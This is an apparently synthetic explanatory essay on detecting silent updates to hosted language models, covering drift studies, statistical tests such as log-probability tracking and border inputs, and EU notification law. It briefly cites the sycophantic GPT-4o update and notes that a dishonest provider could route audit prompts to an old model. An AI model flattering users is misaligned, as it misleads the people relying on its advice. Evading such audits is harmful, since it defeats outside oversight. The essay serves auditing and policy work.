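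The last promise addresses a weakness in any trigger that lets the provider decide which updates are important. OpenAI seems to have sincerely thought this update was minor, and learned otherwise only after releasing it to everyone.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse without telling them. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and then say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and answered only yes or no.

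Those figures come from a revised version of the study. Chen and colleagues' original summary, from July 2023, reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, but every number in that test was prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested both versions on 500 composite numbers as well. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost capability.

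The revised study supports Narayanan and Kapoor about the June version, which labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite. The March version's 84% accuracy is harder to explain as guessing. If it got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, while Chen and colleagues picked composites at random, and about four-fifths of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version may have detected the easy factors and answered "prime" for the rest.

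The code-writing result had a similar problem. The test required output to run exactly as written, and the June version failed more often because it added text around the code. Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

A change in behaviour matters for re-review even if the model's capability is intact, because safety tests mostly measure behaviour and software that expects a worked answer may fail when it gets a single word. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had got worse but complained that nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation. The study comparing the two snapshots can't show that a pinned version changed, because OpenAI had labelled them as different versions. It shows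 how much the model behind an alias could change in three months.

### Detecting a change from outside

To check whether a supposedly fixed model has changed, an outsider can compare two sets of answers:

1. Send some fixed prompts to the model several times each, always with the same settings, and keep the answers.
2. Send the same prompts again later.
3. Calculate a number that measures how different the two sets of answers are.
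4. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and calculate the number again. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
5. If the real difference is larger than, say, 99% of the random ones, conclude that the model has changed.

The shuffling in step 4 is a permutation test, which shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. It is necessary because models often give different answers to the same prompt. The cut-off in step 5 determines the rate of false alarms. At a 5% rate, an auditor who tested one unchanged model every hour would get about 438 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter rule.

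Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers position by position. The more positions at which two answers have the same token, the more similar they are. The measure of difference between sets A and B is then

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

which should be close to zero if the model hasn't changed. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

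Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is a particular model as served by a particular company, and these served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with the company before publication.)

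### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Some APIs return, along with the answer, the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these to make testing far cheaper. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and calculates

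*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* before and after, and *n* is the number of tokens. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 to −0.7, −1.2 and −3.1, then *S* is 0.2. A permutation test shows whether that is more than chance would produce.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The newer method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. With the temperature at zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but at a border input it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one token more likely, and then only that token appears.

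The tester finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. The tester samples these prompts 50 times for reference and later checks five of them, three times each. If each prompt has two equally likely output tokens, an unchanged model has a one-in-four chance of giving the same token all three times for one prompt, and about a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so for all five.

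The table compares how well the methods detect small, deliberate changes to open models. The score is the chance that a test gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | What it uses | Score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers of 50 tokens | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Whether the answers are right | 0.88 | $332 |
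| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | The text of one token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The border-input score comes from a later experiment with more models, so the small difference between it and the log-probability tracking score isn't meaningful. Both methods could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints on live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers also asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give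 details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The border-input method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints over 23 days. One was Together AI's redirection of the Mistral model, which the company's changelog confirmed.

### What the tests can't show

These tests can't show whether a change matters for safety. A tiny fine-tune, a new type of chip and the sycophantic GPT-4o update could all be flagged in the same way. Gao and colleagues found that their measure of difference was only moderately linked to the gap in accuracy on a programming test, explaining about 39% of the variation in that gap. Neither they nor Chauvin and colleagues tested whether a larger difference means a greater change in safety.

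Failing to detect a change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. A new filter for questions about biological weapons wouldn't affect the answer to a test prompt like "x", and a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some unofficial resellers' answers differed from those of the official models, but warns that passing such a test doesn't certify that a seller is serving the right model.

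A host might also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small model against its own 4-bit copy. With a suitable prompt, 42% of the copy's answers were recognisable, but with a more predictable prompt only 6% were, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. If a host sends a share *ε* of requests to the copy, and a share *q* of the copy's answers are recognisable, an auditor needs about ln(1/*δ*)/(*εq*) requests to limit the chance of missing the substitution to *δ*. For *ε* = 0.1, *q* = 0.42 and *δ* = 0.05, that is about 72 requests.

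Outsiders testing a closed model also lack a reliable reference. They can compare this week's answers with last week's, but they have no answers known to come from the checkpoint in the system card. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the user interface and have no access to internal logs. Cryptographic proofs could connect an answer to particular weights, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Methods that need less computation require the provider's cooperation.

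The tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run other tests. Log-probability tracking flagged about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an auditor tracking 189 endpoints would get roughly 160 alarms a year and could run a short safety test after each one.

### Who has to be told about a change

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date, including the information they give to companies that build on the model, but Schnurr finds the Act "largely silent" on how companies in the supply chain should notify each other about modifications. The maker of a high-risk system is in a somewhat better position, because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and assistance it needs. A recruitment vendor could use that agreement to require notice before its supplier replaces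 the underlying model.

Consumers have a more direct right under the EU's Digital Content Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019). Article 19 covers digital services supplied over a period of time. If a company changes such a service beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract and the law's quality requirements, then:

- the contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it;
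- the consumer must not have to pay extra;
- the company must inform the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unmodified version at no extra cost and that version still meets the requirements.

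The GPT-4o update shows how much the directive's protection depends on the company's foresight. OpenAI would have owed its European consumers clear information about any change that went beyond maintenance. Its release notes were probably not enough, since OpenAI admitted that they contained too little. But OpenAI expected an improvement, so it had no reason to send the advance warning required for harmful changes. By the time it learned otherwise, a right to cancel was of little use to someone who had already acted on bad advice. The directive also doesn't protect business customers or require anyone to test the new version.

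Beyond these laws, customers depend mostly on contracts and providers' policies, which vary. OpenAI has promised to announce updates in ChatGPT, Together AI publishes a changelog, and Nebius wouldn't discuss individual changes. Providers also retire old snapshots. In 2023, OpenAI kept them for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, so developers had to move to newer versions regularly. Unlike a silent update, a retirement date gives customers time to test the replacement.

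### Testing unreleased versions on the public

Providers often test new versions on users before the official release. Besides A/B tests, Schnurr describes private previews for selected business customers and public comparison sites such as LMArena, where people judge the answers of different models.

It is unclear whether the AI Act's duties already apply during a public trial of a general-purpose model. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 provides a regulated route for real-world testing, but only for high-risk systems. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, so a public trial of one either falls within the exemption or may trigger the full set of duties.

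A provider could argue that the exclusion of real-world testing from the research exemption doesn't affect models, because Article 3(57) of the EU AI Act defines such testing as the testing of an AI system for its intended purpose. On that reading, a company could let millions of people use an unreleased model and treat it as research. The opposite reading would treat even a preview for ten volunteers as a release, which would discourage a useful way of finding faults. Early volunteer trials like those OpenAI plans might have exposed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update before the update reached everyone.

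The exemption is harder to claim for an update, because the Commission's lifecycle rule treats the update and the version already on the market as the same model. A signatory to the Code of Practice would then have to complete any required assessment before an A/B test of a materially changed version. But a new model on a comparison site could be exempt, even though nobody outside the company has used it before.

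The Commission could resolve this by exempting only small, short trials whose participants have consented, and by requiring basic safety tests first. An ordinary A/B test would often fail the consent requirement, because the provider assigns users at random and may not tell them.

### A compressed copy under the old name

In change E, a provider replaces a model with a compressed copy and keeps the name. If the model is general-purpose, the provider doesn't need permission, but it must update its documentation and, if the model has systemic risk, decide whether the change is material enough for a new assessment. A separate company that quantises an open model uses almost no training compute, so it falls below the one-third threshold for becoming the provider. European consumers should receive clear notice, although a growing number of users can be a valid reason for the change. A business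 customer is entitled to the notice its contract promises.

Suppose the law firm from change B uses a pinned version of the model. It could probably detect the replacement for a few dollars a year with one of the newer methods. It would know that the answers had changed, but not that quantisation was the cause or whether the copy still refused dangerous requests. To find out, the firm would have to run its own safety test or ask the provider, which might not answer.

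If the provider used the copy only when its servers were busy, the firm could miss it by testing at night, so it should test during the hours when its lawyers use the model. A distilled copy might be easier to detect than a quantised one, since Gao and colleagues found that their test could nearly always distinguish models from different families. The test was less reliable for closely related models, detecting a switch between the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-3.1 only 75% of the time.

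### Version logs, fixed snapshots and urgent fixes

Regulators could require providers to keep a public version log. Each entry would give the time of a change, the model names affected, the part that changed (such as the weights, system prompt, filters or numerical precision) and the tests the provider had run. This would cost much less than a new assessment, and it would not delay safety fixes if providers could add the entry when they made the change. Requiring advance notice might have prevented OpenAI from changing GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night.

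Some details would help attackers. If an entry explained exactly which jailbreak a new filter blocked, attackers could use that jailbreak on services that hadn't yet fixed the same weakness. The public entry could record only that a filter had changed, while the regulator received the details.

Fixed snapshots keep a customer's own tests valid for longer and let reviewers compare old and new versions side by side. Requiring them is more difficult, because a snapshot also preserves the model's faults. If customers had been entitled to keep the April version of GPT-4o for a year, OpenAI might have had to keep serving a model it knew to be harmful.

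The cost depends on whether the provider must only store old versions or also serve them. Twelve monthly snapshots of a 70-billion-weight model are cheap to store because they take up less than two terabytes. Serving all of them takes at least 24 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even if hardly anyone uses them. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used to calculate DeepSeek's training costs, this would cost about $420,000 a year, and much more for a larger model.

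It therefore seems reasonable to require providers to store every released version for inspection but to serve old ones only for a limited notice period. Providers should be able to end that period early for a serious safety fault if they record the reason in the log. They could also add filters to a pinned version immediately. That version would then be less fixed, but customers would at least know when its behaviour might have changed.

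A provider could leave changes out of its log, but outside tests would make this riskier. If a test detected a lasting change with no matching entry, a regulator would have a specific date to ask about. The provider might have concealed an update, or it might have been unaware of a fault like those in Claude's serving software.
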